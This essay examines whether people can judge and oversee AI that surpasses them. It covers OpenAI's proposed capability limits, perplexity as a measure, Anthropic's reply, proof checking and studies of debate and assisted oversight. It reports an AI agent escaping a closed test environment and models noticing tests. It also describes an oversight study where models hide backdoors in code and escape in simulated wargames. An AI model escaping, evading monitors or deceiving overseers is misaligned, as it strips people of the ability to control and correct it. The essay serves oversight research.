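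The best reply is to revise the comparison so that the AI has to exceed humanity's ability to judge its work. Step 5 should then say: "Once an AI can produce work whose serious flaws no arrangement of people would find, reorganising people won't restore direct judgement." This makes the argument more convincing, but much of the evidence about superhuman AI then has little bearing on it. For example, an AI that proves theorems nobody else could prove has outdone humanity at finding proofs, but its proofs may still be among the easiest of its products to oversee.

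The difficulty of checking work also depends on the task. Mathematicians can judge a finished proof by agreed rules, but no such rules exist for a company's ten-year strategy. The strategy's results take years to arrive, and even then nobody knows what a different strategy would have achieved.

The difficulty of checking also depends on whether the overseers want to reject bad work or approve good work. Suppose the software for the water plant has 20 flaws that people can find, and each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding any given flaw. A single reviewer has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one, which is enough to reject the software, but ten reviewers have only a 56% chance of finding all 20 between them. Bad work from a more skilled AI is also harder to reject, because it has fewer flaws. If the software has only one flaw, a single reviewer has a 30% chance of finding it, even if that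 flaw could poison a city.

### A threshold nobody can measure

Researchers can test a random sample of adults or a panel of virologists, but there is only one humanity, and they can't try every way of organising its eight billion people. If one team fails to find the flaws in an AI's work, a different team might still find them, so a team's failure never proves that the AI has surpassed humanity as a whole.

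Comparing reviewers with each other doesn't reveal how many flaws people can't find. Suppose the software has 100 flaws, 20 of which no person can find. Two independent reviewers find 30 each, with about 11 in common. A standard way to estimate the total is to multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap. This gives roughly 80, because the method covers only the flaws that people can find.

Planting known flaws works better. Engineers can insert 50 faults into a program, give it to reviewers and count how many the reviewers report. But people can probably find most faults that people invent, so testers would also want faults designed by an AI, or real ones that were discovered only after an accident.

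A success is more informative than a failure, because if any team can find the flaws, humanity can. A regulator could therefore ask the developer to present a team that catches a stated share of planted flaws in the time available. If the developer can't, the regulator would have reason enough to withhold approval, whether or not the AI has surpassed humanity as a whole, because nobody has shown that people can judge its work.

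So the threshold is useful mainly for understanding what would go wrong. Regulators don't need to locate it exactly, but they need to decide what to do if developers can no longer present such an arrangement.

### Limiting the tasks or limiting the AI

One option is to give AI only work that people can judge. Scalable oversight is research into overseeing AI on tasks that are too hard for people to judge unaided, and a common example is running a company. The opening post of *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, an online discussion, argues that nobody should be trying to build an AI chief executive. It says developers should instead make AI reliable at simpler tasks that people feel competent to judge, either unaided or with conventional tools.

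The post's main concern about assisted overseers, people who judge an AI with help from other AI systems, is that the reasoning can be circular. We trust the new system because a trusted assistant approved it, but nobody has yet shown how to build the first trustworthy assistant. The post says assistants could still provide an extra check if a developer released a system only when unaided people and assisted people both judged it safe. It also predicts that all the human labour in the world won't be enough to make AI reliably safe unless AI learns more from each piece of human feedback.

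A commenter in the same discussion argues that the danger comes from how capable a system is, whatever job people give it. A model capable enough to run a company keeps that capability when it is restricted to simple tasks, and anyone who retrains it could cause a catastrophe. The commenter would rather stop developers from building such models. The original poster answers that limits on tasks and limits on capability are compatible, since a world worried enough to adopt one would probably adopt the other.

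The reply seems stronger where an AI might deceive its overseers, because a deceptive system may not stay within its assigned task. Task limits make more sense when the concern is honest mistakes. People can correct a bad translation more easily than a bad corporate strategy.

### OpenAI's "relative to people"

By autumn 2026, AI companies were discussing limits on AI capability. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) describes such limits as a major topic at The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits of this kind in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

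The proposal's two principles are that developers should agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each limit. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. When one of its AI agents broke out of a closed test environment in September, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says set it back against competitors.

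The principles don't specify which people AI is being compared with. Leading models are already well past a typical person on many tests, and models have passed the best human in chess and in several programming contests. OpenAI's stated aim is to preserve "humanity's control over its own future", which suggests a comparison with humanity as a whole.

The limits can also loosen as human abilities grow. An ordinary person's unaided abilities won't grow much in the next few years, but institutions and tools can improve quickly, so this too suggests a collective standard. But if the tools include AI, each better model makes people more capable and so loosens the limit on the next one. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary named after OpenAI's post, thinks the proposal amounts to no limits. That may be too harsh, since OpenAI would also require proof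 of safeguards. But as Constantin points out, the post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

A limit on how far AI may exceed people still allows it to exceed them by some margin. By the argument above, people can no longer judge an AI's work directly once it can hide flaws from every human arrangement, even if its margin is small. OpenAI is concerned about the size of the margin. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Anyone who accepts some margin has to rely on something other than direct judgement to keep control.

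This may be why the first threshold depends on whether people can still monitor what models do. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed "common limits" that developers wouldn't cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone. An example would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Pachocki expects today's methods of checking models to keep getting less reliable, and models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

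Monitoring a model can require much less skill than judging its work. Few people could assess a new computer chip design, but anyone can understand a model that writes "I will delete the log so that nobody notices". Developers can also test a monitor by having a model misbehave on purpose and counting how often the monitor catches it, a test they can't run on humanity as a whole.

People can monitor an AI only as long as they can follow what they see. *Davidmanheim's Shortform* (2025) describes two possibilities. In chess, people can watch the games of AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human, and mostly see what it is doing. Other kinds of intelligence might keep growing until people can't understand them at all. In the first case, people could monitor an AI far more capable than they are, but in the second, even a complete and honest record of its reasoning wouldn't help them much.

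### What perplexity measures

To tell when a model reaches a limit, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. At 25%, its perplexity is 4. Lower is better.

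In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, an enormous amount of text. Developers then use various techniques to harness that intelligence. Perplexity would therefore track the source of new abilities even when nobody knows which abilities will appear. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know which ones.

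Perplexity can show which of two models predicts text better, but not how either model's abilities compare with those of the people overseeing it. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues measured how well people predict the next token and found that they did worse than even the smallest version of GPT-3, a model from 2020. By that measure, AI had already surpassed people when it could do very little of their work. A reviewer who is bad at predicting the next word can also still notice that a program will poison the water.

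No one knows how to convert a perplexity score into a list of abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Without such a prediction, a developer can't use the score to tell in advance when models will be able to evade monitoring.

Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable either. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models assign the same probability to a passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the first might have a log-perplexity of 1.0 and the second would then have 0.77. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this isn't hard,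 and that they hadn't yet proposed a specific rule.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published the company's figures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) identifies three drawbacks to basing a limit on perplexity.

Perplexity measures only the result of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things such as solving problems and writing code. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, another name for log-perplexity, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but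 scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was less capable.

Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period. GPT-5.2 was released almost three years after GPT-4 and did far better on the GPQA science test, yet the two models had similar perplexity. Small samples and changes in how the models divide text make the perplexity comparison uncertain.

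How much progress a perplexity limit would allow is uncertain. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among models anyone can download, those at a fixed perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best ones (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less, because companies would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

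Kaplan's second concern is cheating. A developer could easily change its training so that the model's loss looked worse while its abilities stayed about the same. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that it is easy to manipulate deliberately.

The third is that a limit on the first stage, though meant to help people keep control, would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that behaves in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

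Thresholds based on computation have a similar weakness. Kaplan says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill requires testing only above that threshold, so it would not require testing for most of these models.

Kaplan would add three measures to perplexity: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Only the second directly compares an AI with the people and programs watching it. The result of an evasion test would apply only to the monitor tested, so a company that changed its monitor, or cut the monitor's staff to a tenth, would have to run the test again.

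Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that any measure of capability is a good basis for slowing down, because companies would keep finding better training methods while they waited and nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue. He would prefer limits on computing power, or delays before companies use new models. Kaplan suggests combining his measures with a delay proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. After training an internal model that could advance the frontier, a company would wait for a period before using it to develop stronger AI, which would give overseers more time to examine it.

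## Whether people can check work they could not have done

A waiting period before companies use a new model gives overseers more time, but this helps only if they can recognise faults. People can easily spot faults in some work that none of them could have done. For other work, nobody knows the right answer, and a system that is better than its judges may look worse to them.

### An answer that a student can check

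The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near a point. If the determinant isn't zero there, the map is reversible close to that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible, so two different points can never land in the same place.

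On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who later announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the single point (−1/4, 0, 0). The last of its three formulas is

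2*z*₁ − 3*z*₁²*z*₂ − *z*₁³*z*₃.

For the second point this gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, as it should. The other two formulas are longer but no harder. A student needs some calculus and patience to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere.

Mathematicians failed for 87 years to find a map that disproves the Jacobian conjecture, but a competent student can check the one that has now been found. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calls the verification extremely quick but thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. About 1,300 coefficients in the determinant must all be zero, and a map of this size has only a few hundred coefficients to adjust.

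Understanding the result took only slightly longer than checking it. A day after the announcement, Tao published a version of a geometric explanation. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to write it as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one, which is why the map sends three points to the same place. Tao still has no fully satisfying geometric reason for one step, and the conjecture remains open in two dimensions. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain which terms appear in the map but regard its coefficients as unexplained. Tao's construction produces the coefficients, so the disagreement seems to be about what counts as an explanation.

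### What a proof checker guarantees

Most proofs are much harder to check than a single counterexample. Mathematicians can leave much of the checking to Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can verify. The author writes a formal statement and a proof, and a small program at the core of Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone understands it.

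If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless Lean's core program has a bug or the author has added an axiom. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, and a second checker makes an undetected bug less likely. Ramos and colleagues verified the Jacobian map in Isabelle, an independently developed proof checker, and Lean versions appeared the same day.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. If someone wrote the Jacobian conjecture's condition as "the determinant is non-zero at some point" instead of "at every point", the map that squares a number would be a counterexample. Its derivative is 2 at the point 1, but it sends both 1 and −1 to 1, so it has no inverse. Lean would accept the proof, even though it would not disprove the actual conjecture. Part of the Isabelle work guards against this sort of mistake by proving that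 the entries in the formal Jacobian are the right ones for the map.

Judging a theorem's statement is usually much less work than judging its proof. Someone checking the unit distance result has to read the statement and its definitions closely, but can leave the 1.2 million lines of proof to the computer. They need to know the subject well enough to notice a wrong definition.

Outside mathematics, the hard part of a formal proof is often stating what to prove. Engineers could prove that a water plant's control software never opens two particular valves at once, but not that the software is safe, because nobody can write down everything that "safe" should rule out.

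### Correct but not understood

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed the rules for its 2027 meeting because of AI tools. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, authors can now use these tools to settle major open questions that they don't understand themselves. The organisers fear that such authors won't be able to answer basic questions about their results or say what researchers should try next.

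Authors may use AI, but STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and limits each to five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. At least one author must record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. That rule would serve no purpose if review were meant only to establish whether theorems are true.

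The rules are evidence of what experts in the field expect, but STOC gives no count of papers whose authors didn't understand them. The organisers call the changes experiments, but the changes show that a committee of 99 specialists no longer takes a correct proof as a sign that its authors understand it. Until recently that was a fairly safe assumption, because somebody had to understand a proof to write it.

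Understanding also matters for oversight. Someone who doesn't understand a result can confirm that a checker accepted it, but is less likely to notice if the formal statement is subtly wrong or if the result makes another system unsafe.

The number of papers is another problem. STOC received about 800 in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. Its public list has 1,665. If every paper had three readers from the committee, each member would have to read about 50. Members can share the work with outside reviewers, and both may use AI. But if AI speeds up writing papers more than reviewing them, reviewers will have less time for each one, even if every paper is easier to check than to write.

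### Testing a model without the right answers

Many judgements cannot be checked against a proof. If annotators disagree about whether a film review is positive, researchers usually take a majority vote as the correct answer, so a model can never score higher than the vote. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) gives a way to show that a model is more accurate than the average annotator even if nobody knows the true answers.

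Their method starts from how often people agree. Suppose two annotators are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 64% of the items, so they must agree on at least 64%. Working backwards, if two equally accurate annotators agree 64% of the time, neither can be right more than 80% of the time. For *K* annotators, the average accuracy is at most

√(the sum of P(*i* and *j* agree) over all *i* and *j*, divided by *K*²).

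This counts each annotator's perfect agreement with herself, which makes the limit too high when there are only a few annotators. Leaving out those terms gives a tighter, approximate limit. Both versions assume that when one annotator is right, the others are at least as likely as usual to be right.

Xu and colleagues then use the model's rate of agreement with the majority vote as a minimum for its accuracy. The model's true accuracy is at least this high if, whenever the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true answer as any particular wrong one. If that minimum is above the upper limit for people, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

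| Task | Limit for the average annotator (approximate) | Limit for the average annotator (strict) | Minimum for the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, five grades | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% |

The models in the table date from 2020 or earlier. On the sentence task, which had 10,000 test items, the method gave more than 99.9% confidence that the best model beat the average annotator. On classifying reviews as positive or negative, which had 1,821 items, it gave only 62%. On the five-grade task it couldn't certify any model, but this doesn't show that the models were worse than people.

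Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions by asking ten online workers to name the most common colour or shape in 100 generated images, where the true answer was known. Both assumptions held in that test, but its models had learned from correct labels. Most language models learn from human labels and can pick up common human mistakes. If most annotators think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and a model has learned the same mistake, the method counts the model's error as evidence of accuracy. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few true answers as a check.

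The method compares a model with the average annotator, who is probably closer to a typical person than to an expert. It can't show that a model is better than the annotators' pooled judgement, because the majority vote always agrees with itself. It can also fail to recognise an excellent model. Even a perfect model agrees with the majority only as often as the majority is right, so its minimum may fall below the limit for the average annotator.

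### When better answers look like mistakes

Manheim thinks this difficulty affects most work that has no competition to settle who is better. He imagines researchers in 1970 grading chess programs by asking grandmasters to rate their moves. That would have worked for decades, because better programs would have played more like grandmasters. It would have started to fail by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters prefer aren't always the ones that win.

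He applies the same reasoning to medicine. Suppose 1,000 scans include 50 cancers that radiologists can see and 20 that they can't. An AI that finds all 70 and raises no false alarms is perfect. But if radiologists supply the answer key, 20 of the AI's 70 warnings count as false alarms, and the AI looks worse than a program that finds only the 50.

In this example, doctors can eventually check the AI's warnings, because some of those patients will have visible cancers a year later. A hospital could list the disputed warnings and follow up, though Manheim doubts that many will. Treatment recommendations are harder to check. If an AI recommends a drug that every doctor thinks is wrong, they won't prescribe it, and nobody will learn whether it would have worked.

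The argument is convincing for tests whose answers come from expert opinion, but many tasks have outcomes that don't depend on opinion. A clinical trial can compare two treatments even if doctors don't understand why one is better, provided they are willing to try both. But some outcomes measure only part of what matters. Manheim says self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers but also keep to the speed limit, so we can't tell whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

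### Overseers with AI help

With help, people might be able to judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. In an early test in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues asked people to answer difficult questions while talking to a language model. The people did better with the model than they or the model did alone, which seemed to show that they could tell when the model was wrong.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggest a simpler explanation, that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of the questions, including 70% of those she doesn't know. Together they score 82%, even though she judges none of the model's answers. Their advantage over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything she does.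 On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly, though they may have talked longer about questions they found harder.

Researchers have also tested debate, in which two AI systems or people argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. In 2023 and 2024, several studies compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser. Julian Michael and colleagues found that human judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the advisers in these experiments had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the adviser would therefore be right only 50% of the time. Debate can improve on consultancy under these conditions and still be less accurate than simply believing a model that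 is right 90% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues used a more realistic setup. They recruited 192 people online, gave them questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and told them it was usually but not always correct. Half read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people checked long answers by searching the internet, some with guidance from GPT-4 on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones.

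The most encouraging result comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The researchers also built an AI system that searched for evidence and judged each of the 1,918 sentences true or false. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for single online workers and 80.6% for a majority vote of the workers.

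The AI was much less accurate when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Giving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the people could see the AI's search results and quotations, it reached 91.3%.

The workers' accuracy depended heavily on what they were shown. Without help, individuals were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had got wrong. Seeing only the evidence raised their accuracy to 79.3% where the AI was right and didn't reduce it where the AI was wrong. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts as well raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate where it was wrong. Having the AI argue both sides made little difference,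 perhaps because the arguments were so long that people ignored them.

These gains may not last. Workers who had practised were right 82.7% of the time on the full set without help. The evidence gave them no measurable benefit, and seeing the AI's verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Some of the workers behind the 91.3% figure had taken part before, so practice may account for part of that improvement. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which could make the result look slightly better than it would on new sentences.

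The arrangement also depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. By the study's figures, the best version still made about 167 mistakes, and roughly 125 of them were in sentences that the AI was confident about and nobody checked. If an AI was confidently wrong or deliberately misleading, people might never check any of its mistakes. A company could reduce this risk by also having people check a random sample of the confident answers.

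Two newer studies also tested debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps a weaker judge decide which of a stronger model's answers to reward in training. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges became more accurate after debates, but weaker AI judges mostly didn't, and some became less accurate. Experiments that use weak AI judges as stand-ins for people may therefore underestimate how much debate helps people.

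### A growing gap in ability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight fails as the overseen system gets stronger. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping oversight. They compared the results with the models' general ratings, which use the same formula as chess ratings but come from people choosing between two models' answers. A gap of 400 points means people would prefer the higher-rated model's answers about 91% of the time.

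The researchers then estimated how well a chain of overseers would work. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps are easier, but every one must succeed. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, the whole chain has a 59% chance. The table gives their estimates for the best number of steps when the total gap is 400.

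| Game | What the stronger model tries to do | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge of its side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Avoid being identified as the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a company in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the gap grows. The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who flips a coin succeeds half the time. In the code game, stronger models won more often mainly because more of their hidden functions worked. Among the functions that worked, those written by stronger models were no more likely to get past the Guard.

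These estimates are pessimistic about oversight, but they don't show how well people would do, because all the players were language models acting out roles. Engels and colleagues say that a person would often find the hidden functions obvious. Nobody has measured a comparable curve for human overseers, individually or in teams.

### Pairs that do worse than the better partner

An overseer who has the last word can also make good work worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

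The result depended on who was better alone. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved their results by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people made its results worse by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

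Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would be at about the 36th percentile of the better partner's results.

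Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new review included a score for the AI working alone, so the second figure is based on a small part of the evidence. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. But two reviews that used different methods and had almost no papers in common found the same pattern, which makes it hard to dismiss.

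In the new review, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, although the researchers warn that this doesn't prove cause and effect. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reexamined the papers in the earlier review and found that most experiments gave people little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Combinations tended to do better when people found out whether their answers had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people got this feedback and worse results when they didn't.

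The experiments in both reviews measured performance on ordinary tasks, so they don't show how often people would stop a rare disaster or catch an AI that was trying to deceive them.

### Whose judgement the experiments tested

| Study | Who judged the AI's work or supplied the human answers | Comparison class |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Paid annotators | The average annotator, closest to a typical person |
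| Recchia and colleagues | Online participants without specialist knowledge | Typical people, one at a time |
| Jain and colleagues | Online workers | Typical people, and the pooled judgement of about six |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Human judges and weaker AI models | Individuals |
| Engels and colleagues | Language models | No humans |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Doctors, students, online workers and others | A mixture of typical people and experts, mostly individuals |
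| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Online workers and others | A similar mixture |

None of these studies gave a difficult case to an organised team of experts with weeks to work on it. The closest was the fact-checking study, where a majority vote raised accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 80.6%. But the workers voted separately, so they couldn't discuss a sentence, pass it to someone who knew the subject or divide up the research. Groups often outperform their best members by doing these things.

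Mathematics comes closer to testing whether humanity as a whole can check such work, because anyone can examine a published proof and hundreds of specialists may do so. But checking is also easiest in mathematics. There is almost no experimental evidence on how many flaws a well-organised group could find in a corporate strategy or an unfamiliar medical treatment.

Such experiments are hard to run because researchers need to know the right answers. Jain and colleagues got theirs from especially careful human raters, and they expect this to get harder as AI catches up with experts. If the overseers are the best specialists available, no better group exists to check their work. Researchers could instead use questions that events will settle later, as forecasting tournaments do, or plant faults in the work being checked.
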